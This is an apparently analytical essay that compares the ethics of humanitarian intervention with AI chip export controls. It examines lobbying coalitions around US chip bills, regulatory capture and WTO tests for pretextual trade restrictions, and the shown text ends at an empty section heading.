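Humanitarian intervention is the use of military force in another country, without its government's consent, to stop grave abuses of people who are not the intervener's own citizens. Like export controls on AI chips, it is a kind of coercion that states defend as a service to humanity and often gain from. Those controls are only a few years old, but philosophers and lawyers have argued about humanitarian intervention for decades. Hardly any government has sent its army abroad solely to stop such abuses, so anyone who defends these interventions has to decide how much self-interest to tolerate, and can test the answer on real wars.

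### Right intention

Just war theory usually sets six conditions for a state to go to war: a just cause, proper authority, right intention, last resort, a reasonable prospect of success, and proportionality. Right intention means that the state must fight for the sake of the just cause. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas wrote that people who wage war should intend to advance good or avoid evil, and that a wicked intention can make a war unlawful even if its cause is just. *The indispensable mental element of justification* (Steinhoff, 2020) notes that Aquinas supported this with a passage in which Augustine condemns "the cruel thirst for vengeance" and "the lust of power". Those are emotions and motives rather than aims, so the tradition has never separated intention from motive very clearly.

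Some philosophers now want to drop the requirement of right intention. Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins argue that it is hard to interpret the requirement in a way worth keeping. It might mean that a state must plan to follow the other rules of just war while it pursues its cause. But a state with no such plan has little prospect of winning justly, so the condition about prospects already rules its war out. Or it might mean that the motives behind the war must be good. That would make wars much harder to justify, but it may also start an infinite regress, presumably because one can always ask for the motive behind a motive. Janzen (2016) also wants to discard the requirement, arguing in *A Critique of the Right Intention Condition* that it adds nothing essential to judgments about whether a war is just.

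Steinhoff keeps right intention as a requirement that a state know that the other conditions hold, and he now defines this knowledge as justified true belief. He begins with a private killing. Jill has always wanted to murder Earl because she does not like his nose, and she shoots him dead in a restaurant. She does not know that Earl was about to murder a business rival there, or that shooting him was the only way to prevent it. Most legal scholars who discuss such cases deny that Jill's act was justified.

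Steinhoff's main argument, which does not depend on anyone's reaction to Jill, starts by supposing that only the facts count and what people know is irrelevant. Force is justified only when nothing milder would work, and something milder nearly always would. Jill could have shot the gun out of Earl's hand if she had known exactly where to aim. A government could scare an aggressive dictator into negotiating by telling him where all his bunkers are and what he ate yesterday. Nobody knows such things, but if knowledge is irrelevant, no real war would ever be justified. Steinhoff concludes that a usable rule has to refer to what the agent can know. That requirement still does not exclude greed as a motive. An opponent could instead refer to what a reasonable observer would believe and ignore the agent's own state of mind. Steinhoff admits that this is consistent but thinks it makes little sense.

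### Four wars

On 25 March 1971 the Pakistani army began a campaign of mass killing in East Pakistan, and about ten million people fled to India in the following months. India armed Bengali rebels, went to war openly in December after Pakistan bombed its airfields, and accepted the Pakistani army's surrender in Dhaka on 16 December. East Pakistan became Bangladesh, so India had both stopped the killing and split its main enemy in two.

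Vietnam invaded Cambodia on 25 December 1978, after repeated Khmer Rouge attacks across the border, and captured Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979. The invasion ended a regime under which well over a million people had died. Vietnam then installed a new government and kept troops in the country until 1989.

Tanzania's war began in October 1978, when the army of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin invaded a strip of Tanzanian territory. Tanzania drove it out, continued into Uganda with Ugandan exiles, and took Kampala in April 1979. Amin fled, but there were more mass killings under Milton Obote in the early 1980s. Vietnam and Tanzania were both defending themselves. Jeangène Vilmer writes in *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness* that "killer regimes are often very bad neighbors," so a state that fights one in self-defense can also help the people living under it.

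The United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq on 19 March 2003, mainly on the ground that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Baghdad fell in April, and nobody found the weapons. Eight million Iraqis voted in a free election in January 2005, during a violent insurgency. Whether this was a humanitarian intervention at all is still the hardest question of the four. In a debate published as the Carnegie Council's *Ending Tyranny in Iraq* (2005), Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, was sure that nobody would have invaded if, just beforehand, a group of Iraqi generals had overthrown Saddam, opened the country to weapons inspectors, and promised to be just as repressive.

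### Must the humanitarian purpose come first?

In 2000, a year after NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Security Council's approval, the Canadian government and several foundations set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty. *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), the commission's report, holds that the primary purpose of an intervention must be "to halt or avert human suffering", whatever other motives the intervening states have. The commission regarded mixed motives as "a fact of life" and saw some use in them, because a government that is spending money and risking soldiers may need to tell its voters that they will benefit.

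The rule also bars a state from using force that aims from the outset to change borders or to advance one armed group's claim to self-determination. A state may not overthrow a regime as an end in itself, although it may have to destroy the regime's ability to harm its own people.

This rule gives awkward results for the wars of the 1970s. Vietnam and Tanzania were chiefly protecting their own territory. India fought alongside a separatist movement, and its victory created a new border. If halting suffering was not the primary purpose of these wars, all three fail the commission's rule for humanitarian intervention, including the two that most clearly ended a slaughter. A defender of the rule could reply that failing it only means a war can't be called "humanitarian", and that Vietnam and Tanzania could appeal to self-defence instead, but then the rule does not settle whether a state may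 fight.

Jeangène Vilmer thinks nobody could apply the rule anyway. He imagines that you are in trouble and someone offers to help. You discover that he has a personal interest. He admits it but insists that he came mainly for your sake, and you have no way to check. Historians may be able to rank a government's motives decades later, when the archives open, but other countries have to decide at the time.

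The commission proposed three kinds of indirect evidence of right intention: whether several countries take part, whether the victims support the intervention, and whether other countries in the region support it. Jeangène Vilmer rejects all three. The American government listed 48 countries as supporters of the Iraq war, and in his view this showed only that their interests had converged. Victims may welcome a rescuer who came for selfish reasons, and in a dictatorship nobody can safely ask them. When Saddam's statue fell in Baghdad, CNN showed joyful Iraqis, while Al-Jazeera showed men upset by the American flag draped over its face. Neighbouring countries also have their own interests, and a superpower can buy their votes.

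He is right that none of this reveals a motive. But allies and neighbours can still usefully limit what the intervener does, for instance by refusing to lend bases for an occupation that has gone on too long.

By his own test, self-interest is acceptable if and only if it is consistent with the humanitarian goal, meaning that the intervener's interests do not oppose those of the people it came to save. Before a war, people can only predict whether this will hold. Afterwards, they can check whether the intervener's troops secured the population before the oil wells, what weapons they used, and whether they stayed longer than necessary or took local resources. India does well by this standard, since its troops left Bangladesh within a few months. Vietnam's record is much more mixed.

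### Judging the rescue and the rescuer

Tesón (2005), in *Ending Tyranny in Iraq*, defends the invasion with John Stuart Mill's version of the distinction between intention and motive. If you pull a drowning man out of a river because he owes you money, you still intend to rescue him, and the rescue is good even though your motive makes you less admirable. Tesón says that if India stopped a genocide because it wanted to dominate the subcontinent, other countries had reason to distrust India and perhaps to resist its ambitions, but the act was still a rescue. He adds that governments should not be purely altruistic, because they have a duty to look after their own citizens.

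Intention does matter on this view, because it determines what kind of act someone performs. Mill's example is a man who saves another from drowning in order to torture him. In Tesón's version, Kevin holds Trevor as a slave, and John takes Trevor away to keep him as his own slave. John has not rescued Trevor, though he would have if he had freed him in the hope that Trevor would repay a loan. Tesón therefore doubts that Vietnam's war was humanitarian, since Vietnam replaced the Khmer Rouge with a harsh dictatorship of its own. But many Cambodians would surely have thought the difference between the two dictatorships mattered more than the similarity.

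A trickier problem is that the line between intention and motive depends on how one describes the act. Tesón says that the invaders intended to liberate Iraq and that their motive was American security. A critic can say that they intended to disarm Iraq and used liberation as a public justification when no weapons turned up. Roth's example of the generals helps to decide between these descriptions, because a new dictator who let in the inspectors would have satisfied a government that wanted disarmament but not one that wanted liberation. Tesón answers that American leaders wanted to spread democracy to make their country safer, so freeing Iraqis was part of the plan. He also shows that they spoke of it before the war, but it is doubtful that they would have invaded for that reason alone.

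Roth does not ask for pure motives either. He wants the dominant purpose to be humanitarian because that purpose affects hundreds of decisions during a war. The army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, had said that preventing chaos would take several hundred thousand troops, but the government sent about 150,000. All fifty air strikes aimed at Iraqi leaders missed them, and the strikes killed scores or even hundreds of civilians. The army also fired rockets that scattered small bombs over populated areas, killing about 1,000 people by Roth's estimate.

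Some of this evidence is less convincing than it looks. By Roth's own account, the US Air Force had stopped using such bombs in populated areas after human rights groups criticised it over Kosovo, but the army had not yet learned the lesson. Both were fighting the same war for the same government, so the government's purpose cannot explain why one was more careful. The decision about troop numbers is better evidence. In any case, an anti-intentionalist can accept Roth's point. *Deploying Racist Soldiers*, for example, holds that a state's reasons matter in war only because they influence how it acts.

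In *Motives, outcomes, intent and the legitimacy of humanitarian intervention*, Bellamy (2004) argues that an intervener's intentions are vital to judging whether the intervention is legitimate. He points out that the usual debate is between people who think humanitarian motives make an intervention legitimate and people who point to the results, as in Cambodia. He draws his alternative from the just war tradition.

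In *Judging armed humanitarian intervention* (2014), Helen Frowe objects that views based on intentions or motives put the intervener's moral character before the interests of the people who need help. She instead requires a sound justification, meaning roughly that only proportionate military force can stop widespread and serious rights violations, and grounds to expect that the intervener's actions will help. She does not say that intentions are never relevant, only that imperfect ones do not make it wrong to avert great suffering. This is persuasive in the case of East Pakistan, because ten million refugees should not have had to stay in camps until India's cabinet no longer had strategic motives.

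An intentionalist can still say that India had a good justification available and did not use it. *Unjust Wars Worth Fighting For* calls such a war justifiable but not justified, because a fact that played no part in a decision cannot justify that decision. A state that wants cheap oil has to ask whether the oil is worth killing people for, and it is not, even if the war would also end a genocide. The article still leaves room for people to help rescue the victims. A soldier may have better reasons for fighting than the government has, and outsiders may have reason to encourage a wrong act when it is the best they can get. For example, they may encourage a racist to give up a foot to save fifty white people, even though he refuses to save fifty others as well without any further sacrifice.

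Grynaviski (2016), in *Intending war rightly*, tries to define right intention without relying on anyone's private thoughts. An intention is right only if the people the intervention is meant to help can endorse the motives behind it, and the intervener can endorse the opportunities the intervention gives those people. Bengalis could easily endorse India's wish to send the refugees home, and probably its wish for a weaker Pakistan. Cambodians could endorse Vietnam's wish for a safe border, but not a wish to run their country. This seems a better way to sort selfish motives than ranking them by strength, because a motive's strength doesn't determine whether it is harmful.

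### What carries over to AI controls

A ban on chip sales resembles humanitarian intervention in that state A coerces state B, says that the whole world will benefit, and is powerful enough to profit from doing so. But a chip ban is milder than military force, and ICISS treats milder coercion more leniently. For example, it rules out war as a response to racial discrimination or the jailing of political opponents, but says that economic sanctions may be appropriate. So if self-interest does not make it wrong to send an army to stop a massacre, it is hard to see why self-interest alone would make it wrong to withhold chips to prevent a pandemic.

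The Bengalis who needed rescue in 1971 were identifiable people in known places, but nobody can name the people a chip ban will save. This difference does not refute Frowe's argument, but it weakens its emotional pull, since it is easier to forgive a rescuer's motives when the victims are in front of you.

 

Someone who would have died in the pandemic without the ban has as strong an interest in it as any refugee had in India's war, whatever A's officials hoped to gain. But the commission's idea of checking whether the victims support the intervention does not work here, because nobody can identify the people the ban would save.

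Grynaviski's test works better because it depends on what people could endorse. The people the ban protects include B's own population. They could endorse A's wish to keep its citizens alive and might tolerate its wish to sell more software, but they could hardly endorse the promise to "maintain global AI dominance" that accompanied the withdrawal of the diffusion rule. Under the other half of the test, A would presumably have to accept what B's people could do once they were safe, including building excellent harmless AI and taking some of A's customers.

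It is also easier to establish that a massacre is happening than that a forecast is right. ICISS does allow force before the killing starts if there is clear evidence that it is likely, because otherwise the world would have to wait for a genocide to begin. Evidence about a future AI model will usually be weaker. And if A's ban succeeds, no disaster occurs, just as none would have occurred if B's laboratories had been harmless. This removes much of the evidence needed to follow Tesón's advice to infer intentions from what an intervener achieves, or to carry out Jeangène Vilmer's review after the event.

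Steinhoff's knowledge requirement becomes more important for the same reason, because it concerns what A's officials had good grounds to believe when they acted. It needs adjusting so that they must know only that the laboratories pose a serious risk, not that they will cause a pandemic, since a risk can be real even if the disaster never comes. The invasion of Iraq is the closest precedent, for reasons that have little to do with oil. The invaders relied on intelligence about secret weapons programmes that outsiders could not check, and it was wrong. Even if they were sincere, they did not know what they claimed to know. A government that asks its allies to join a chip ban should expect them to remember this.

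A pandemic would kill A's citizens as well as B's, so the ban is partly self-defence. ICISS wrote its rules for the rescue of foreigners and warned against confusing them with the rules for a state under attack, though it thought the requirement of right intention should also apply to military action against terrorists. Demanding that A be disinterested would make no sense. A's wish to avoid the disease is selfish, but B's people share it, so only A's wish to win B's customers calls for suspicion.

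One could rewrite the primary-purpose rule to require that reducing danger, no matter to whom, come before commerce. Jeangène Vilmer's objection would still apply, and it would be even harder to rank the motives of a government whose law treats technological leadership as part of national security. The rule fails as a test of motives, but its list of forbidden aims is more useful. Governments could agree that no safety control may be designed to capture a foreign market, just as no intervention may be designed to move a border. They could then compare each control's terms with its stated purpose.

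Jeangène Vilmer's own test still works well here because it does not require anyone to rank motives. A's commercial interest is harmless while it supports the ban, but becomes a problem when A could earn more by selling dangerous chips than by withholding them. Tesón's distinction also still applies, but it supports A less than it first appears to. If A wants B's customers, it resembles the man who frees Trevor to get his loan repaid, but if A stops B's laboratories so that it alone can build the means to make a pandemic virus, it resembles the man who frees Trevor to enslave him.

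Finally, controls can last much longer than wars. The Western embargo on strategic technology for communist countries, which governments coordinated through a committee called CoCom, lasted from 1949 to 1994. Over that time, the officials who imposed a control retire, and their successors keep it for their own reasons. Bellamy's concern with intention therefore has to apply to each renewal as well as to the original decision. Ending the Khmer Rouge's rule in 1979, for example, could not by itself justify Vietnam keeping an army in Cambodia ten years later. ICISS requires an intervention to last no longer than its purpose needs, and the same limit makes sense for a chip ban. A government that knew B's laboratories were dangerous when it imposed the ban also cannot know that they are still dangerous a decade later unless it has checked again.

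## When firms that profit and people who fear AI support the same controls

Even someone who thinks motives don't affect whether a ban is right can worry about who helped draft it. Companies lobby over which products a ban covers, who gets an exemption and how long the ban lasts. If scientists who fear AI and companies that would profit both ask their government for a chip ban, the government may pass one on terms the companies chose.

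### Bootleggers and Baptists

The standard account of such alliances comes from the American economist Bruce Yandle, who joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but many already knew quite a lot. Some companies, meanwhile, feared that he would succeed in abolishing expensive rules that applied to them.

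*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) illustrates this kind of alliance with the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

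Yandle returned to the theory 16 years later in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, where he described how the two groups divide the work. The Baptists make the moral case in public, which lets politicians support the law without embarrassment. The bootleggers stay in the background and spend part of their expected profits on politics. Yandle thinks that neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough to secure a law alone. The Baptists also watch for violations, which the bootleggers would otherwise have to do themselves.

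The theory predicts that the law will take the form that makes money for the less visible partner. Bootleggers wanted a ban on Sunday sales at legal outlets, but they would never have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, even though it might have suited the Baptists better. Yandle's best modern example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers to clean its smoke, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, because power companies now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West. Other signs of such an alliance, according to Yandle, include rules that demand a particular technology and "grandfather" clauses that are easier on existing businesses than on new ones.

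Yandle says that once people learn the theory, they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. This is a weakness as well as a strength, because nearly every rule makes somebody richer. In the early 1990s, protections for the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on only 320,000 acres of its own land, and its profits soared as lumber prices rose. But that doesn't show that the owls needed less forest. The prediction about details is more useful because it can turn out to be false.

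### The chemical industry and the ozone layer

Self-interest can also help a sound rule, and the usual example is the Montreal Protocol. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, resisted controls for about a decade. In 1986, the year after British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, DuPont backed international limits. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to a complete phase-out, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

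DuPont had commercial reasons to change sides. CFCs earned thin profits because many companies could make them. Substitutes were more expensive and harder to develop, which favoured large companies with good laboratories. But few customers would buy substitutes while CFCs were legal. An international agreement also protected American manufacturers from the risk that Washington would restrict them while their European competitors remained unrestricted.

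People disagree about how much these reasons mattered. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that European industrialists suspected American companies of having secretly developed substitutes and of using the ozone scare to take their markets. The timing counts against this suspicion. DuPont had largely stopped its research on substitutes around 1980 and resumed it only in 1986, so it had no finished products to sell when it endorsed limits. It didn't promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, after the treaty was signed and within days of a major scientific report on ozone loss. On this evidence, science and the threat of regulation influenced DuPont first, and the prospect of profit then made it easier for the company to accept controls. The timing isn't conclusive, though, because a company can also resume research when it sees a market coming.

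Even a sound rule can have terms that favour its corporate supporters. The American government gave production allowances to existing CFC manufacturers according to what they had made in 1986. The allowances restricted supply and raised prices, so Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to recover the manufacturers' windfall. HCFCs, the industry's transitional substitutes, also damage ozone, though much less, and governments let companies make them for decades longer. There was a decent safety reason for this, since users would have given up CFCs more slowly without a substitute.

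In the ozone case, DuPont had to give up one of its own products, but an AI company that asks its government to keep chips from foreign competitors usually gives up much less.

### Who wants which AI controls

Supporters of American controls have different motives. Safety advocates fear a catastrophe, security hawks fear the Chinese army, and protectionists want American companies to have first claim on American technology.

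The companies also have different interests. Frontier laboratories, which build the most advanced models, need huge numbers of chips and compete with Chinese laboratories. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft buy chips to rent out, and also design chips that compete with Nvidia's. Chipmakers want as many customers as possible.

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, divided these companies in 2025. *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*, in Outlook Business, reports that the bill would have required companies to certify that they had met American demand before they could get a licence to export advanced AI chips to China or another country of concern. Microsoft publicly supported the bill, and Anthropic also supported it. Officials at Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff that they did too, according to a newspaper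 report that Reuters relayed but could not immediately verify.

The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* points out that Amazon and Microsoft stood to gain priority access to chips under the bill. They would presumably also have paid less if Chinese customers couldn't bid against them. Nvidia stood to lose sales, and it objected that the bill would interfere needlessly with the market. Some officials thought the Commerce Department already had the authority it needed, and Brookings argued that the government would do more for America's lead by expanding clean energy and attracting engineers. Those objections are worth considering even though they suited Nvidia. Congress left the measure out of that year's final defence bill.

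The Chip Security Act, the bill on tracking exported chips, divides the industry differently. Eight House members from both parties introduced it, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, campaigns for it. Dorsey (2026) also supports it in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, defends the bill against claims that it would require GPS tracking or "kill switches".

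Nvidia opposes location checks because it worries about losing overseas customers' trust, and therefore market share, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. That is a legitimate commercial concern, but its trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, made a technical argument in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. Both statements could be true, since Nvidia might be able to do what smaller chipmakers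 can't. Still, if Foster is right, the association publicly questioned the feasibility of requirements that its largest member thought it could meet.

| Company | GAIN AI Act | Chip Security Act | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Against | Against location checks | More customers abroad and fewer doubts about its chips |
| Microsoft | For, publicly | Unclear | First claim on scarce chips |
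| Amazon | For, reportedly in private | Unclear | First claim on scarce chips |
| Anthropic | For | For | More chips for itself and fewer for Chinese competitors |

Anthropic has gone furthest in supporting these controls. In September 2026 it left the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that the council had asked Congress to drop the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act from the annual defence bill, and that Anthropic supports all three. The conservative groups Heritage Action and American Compass also support them.

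Yandle describes a similar departure. In 1998 Shell left an industry coalition that opposed the Kyoto climate treaty, and Friends of the Earth took credit for converting it. Shell's chairman spoke of promoting natural gas in coal-rich countries, and limits on carbon emissions would favor gas. Yandle saw companies of this period as bootleggers dressed as Baptists. Anthropic combines the two roles more completely than Shell did, because its leaders have warned about AI catastrophe for years and it would benefit if Chinese laboratories had fewer chips.

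A company's interests can also lead it to support one control and oppose another. Microsoft favoured a limit on Nvidia's exports, but in July 2026 it joined Nvidia, Meta and more than 20 other companies in opposing broad restrictions on models whose weights anyone can download (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). These positions may be consistent, since chips and models pose different risks, but they fit Microsoft's business interests at least as well as any theory of risk.

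### Opponents have interests too

Opponents of the controls also have interests at stake, which people who suspect the supporters' motives sometimes overlook. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) describes both chipmakers lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill. The government takes a share of some of Nvidia's sales to China, so it has a financial interest too.

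At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of spending years "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk". Huang says Nvidia has complied with export controls. A few days earlier, the company had announced that it would make many foreign cloud providers use its own software for detecting smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The requirement may reduce smuggling, and it may also help Nvidia argue that Congress needn't impose its own system.

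At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that "profit will never come before patriotism" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He described a race that the United States must win, and based his moral case on sovereignty and national security. This fits the finding in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, a 2018 review of Yandle's theory, that the kind of moral argument that succeeds varies greatly between administrations. Safety advocates have adapted to this. The Center for AI Safety, for example, supports its case for the Chip Security Act by pointing to Nvidia chips in Chinese military systems. Such arguments may win more votes in Congress, but a law passed to beat China may not be the best one for preventing a catastrophe.

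### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was encouraging state laws that would hurt start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers, and that the California safety law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

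This is a good reply about the California law, because capture usually produces rules that are easy on established companies and hard on newcomers, and that law does the opposite. The reply is less useful for export controls, which burden Anthropic's Chinese competitors but not its American business. Amodei also said that Anthropic had given up substantial revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, but that loss could be smaller than the benefit of weaker competition.

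OpenAI has faced the opposite charge, that it talks about safety while avoiding regulation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful models. The following month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken the AI Act, partly by arguing that OpenAI's general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. OpenAI said that European officials had asked for its views and that it supported the aim of the law. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws, arguing that differing state rules would hold the country back against China. Anthropic was then citing foreign competition as a reason for more controls abroad.

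None of this shows whether any executive is sincere. Someone who has worried about AI for a decade and now runs an AI company will probably find it easy to believe that the world needs rules that suit the company. Examining the rules is more productive than trying to judge executives' sincerity.

### Comparing a rule with the danger it names

Critics can use Yandle's prediction about details to test a rule without knowing its supporters' motives. They can work out what a rule would need to cover to reduce the danger the supporters name, then compare that with the actual rule's scope, exemptions and thresholds. Where the rule covers more or less than the danger requires, they can ask who benefits from the difference.

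Suppose, for example, that the safety purpose of the GAIN AI Act's domestic priority rule is to stop laboratories in China from building a model that could help a small group make a pandemic virus.

The rule covered only countries under an American arms embargo. Amateurs could also misuse a model built in India or Brazil, so the rule was narrower than the danger would require. Chipmakers benefited because they could keep selling to other countries. But this gap is harmless if the laboratories known to be dangerous are all in China.

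The threshold was a total processing performance of 4,800, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, according to Coinlive's *Amazon Joins Microsoft In Backing Legislation To Restrict Nvidia Chip Exports*. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, falls below this threshold but is good at running already trained models. This gap again favoured Nvidia but not Anthropic, which had already asked the government to stop H20 sales to China (Fortune, 2025).

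The condition for refusing a licence is the part of the bill that fits the danger least. This priority rule required the government to refuse if American customers were still waiting for the chips. A laboratory in China is just as dangerous when American customers have all the chips they want, but the rule then gave the government no reason to refuse. Other export rules could still have blocked the sale, but the safety benefit would then have come from those rules. The priority rule favoured the American companies that buy the most chips, including all three of the bill's best-known corporate supporters.

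The condition makes much more sense if the purpose was to relieve a domestic shortage. A defender could say the purpose was to keep the American lead, but that would only explain why American laboratories should get chips first, not why China should be able to buy the leftovers, which would also shorten the lead. The sponsors more or less stated the shortage purpose openly in the bill's full title. Safety advocates who supported the bill were accepting a supply measure because it might keep some chips out of China.

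The bill would also have let "trusted entities" export chips without a licence. According to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic favoured this exemption, which would have made global operations easier for such companies. Like the diffusion rule's exemptions, this one makes sense as a safety measure only if anyone with good enough security can qualify. If a Japanese cloud company with strong security can't, the exemption benefits its American competitors.

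A gap between a rule and the danger it addresses is evidence that somebody's interests shaped the rule, but it can have other causes. Yandle himself stresses that regulators like simple rules because they are cheap to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. A threshold of 4,800 will be too high for some dangers and too low for others, but officials may still prefer it to judging every chip separately. The gap is stronger evidence of self-interest if a rule that fits the danger better would be just as easy to run. For example, refusing licences whether or not Americans are waiting would be easier, because officials wouldn't have to track the queue.

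The test can also reveal concessions to a rule's opponents. The Chip Security Act, as drafted, would let companies track chips through inspections, location signals or their own attestations. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft excludes consumer hardware, which seems sensible if smugglers mainly want chips for data centres. The attestations are harder to defend as protection against smuggling, because a company deceived by a buyer could sign one in good faith while its chips were in China. Chipmakers benefit most from that option because it is cheap and least likely to worry their customers.

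## How courts and trade tribunals test for pretext

Judges were comparing rules with their stated purposes long before the lobbying over chips began. Treaties and constitutions let governments restrict trade or liberty for some purposes but not others, so a government with a forbidden purpose has a reason to cite a permitted one. Courts have developed quite different tests for such pretexts, including some that almost no government would fail.

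### Disguised restrictions on trade

The World Trade Organization (WTO) hears disputes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty. Members may not discriminate between each other's goods and, with some exceptions, may not ban exports. Article XX lets them break these rules for certain purposes, such as protecting health or public morals. Its opening paragraph, quoted in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, forbids using such measures for arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, or as "a disguised restriction on international trade".

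WTO judges try to detect disguised protectionism from a measure's design rather than from legislators' motives. In 1996 they considered Japan's liquor taxes, which were lower on shochu, a spirit made mostly in Japan, than on vodka and whisky. The Appellate Body ruled against Japan. It said that panels did not need to sort through legislators' many reasons, because "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure" of a measure usually show whether it protects domestic producers. The case concerned tax rules, but panels also examine design and structure under Article XX.

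In January 2026, a World Trade Organization panel examined whether the United States could justify a clean-energy subsidy on moral grounds. The Inflation Reduction Act gave American clean-energy projects a bonus tax credit if they used American steel and enough American parts. The United States admitted that this broke trade rules but argued that it protected public morals against Chinese forced labour, theft and unfair competition. As Zhou (2026) explains in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, a government that makes this defence must prove that the measure is designed to protect morals, is necessary to protect them, and meets the conditions in the opening paragraph of GATT Article XX.

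The United States failed to prove even that the measure was designed to protect public morals. According to *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* (Galbraith and Wu 2026), the law never mentioned morals, and senior officials had promoted it as industrial strategy. A project built with Chinese steel still got the basic credit, which weakens the claim that the law expressed moral disapproval. The bonus also excluded steel from allies that share American objections to forced labour. The panel also cited China's evidence that the United States pursues dominance in energy, AI and semiconductors through its own subsidies and executive orders.

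The exclusion of allies is the most convincing part of this evidence, because a government that wanted to punish forced labour would have had no reason to shut out steel made without it. The talk about jobs is weaker evidence, since politicians talk about jobs whatever the policy.

### Security and the minimum of plausibility

Governments have much more freedom under Article XXI. It lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials, arms or supplies for a military establishment, or if the member takes it in "time of war or other emergency in international relations". An American delegate who helped draft this exception in 1947 warned that if it was too broad, countries would use security as a guise for "measures which really have a commercial purpose".

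No panel had interpreted the exception, as the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025) notes, until the WTO's *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). In 2016 Russia had stopped Ukrainian lorries and trains from crossing their shared border on the way to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. They had to go round through Belarus, and Russia banned some goods altogether. Russia argued that only it could judge its own security, and the United States, which took part as a third party, argued that no panel could review the matter. The panel rejected both arguments and set out what it would review:

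- The panel decides for itself whether there is a war or an emergency.
- The government defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and may not simply relabel trade interests as security. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more specific the government has to be.
- The measure must be at least plausible as a way of protecting those interests.
- If it is, the government alone decides whether the measure is necessary.

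Russia won despite explaining little about its emergency. It described the emergency as a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, saying it could not disclose more. Ukraine argued that Russia's real motive was to punish it for a trade agreement with the European Union. The WTO panel agreed that the 2016 restrictions were a direct response to that agreement, but called this "only a partial explanation", because the agreement was itself part of the dispute that had led to the emergency. *Separating the Political from the Economic* finds obvious economic motives for the restrictions and argues that these cast doubt on their plausibility as security measures. That criticism would matter more if the panel had tested for the main purpose of the restrictions, but its test allows a government to have a commercial motive as long as its security reason is also believable.

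Governments can still fail the test. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but saw no plausible connection between the country's security and its failure to prosecute a company that was pirating a Qatari sports channel. On 9 December 2022 other panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found that the problems the United States described did not amount to an emergency in international relations.

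### China's complaint about the chip controls

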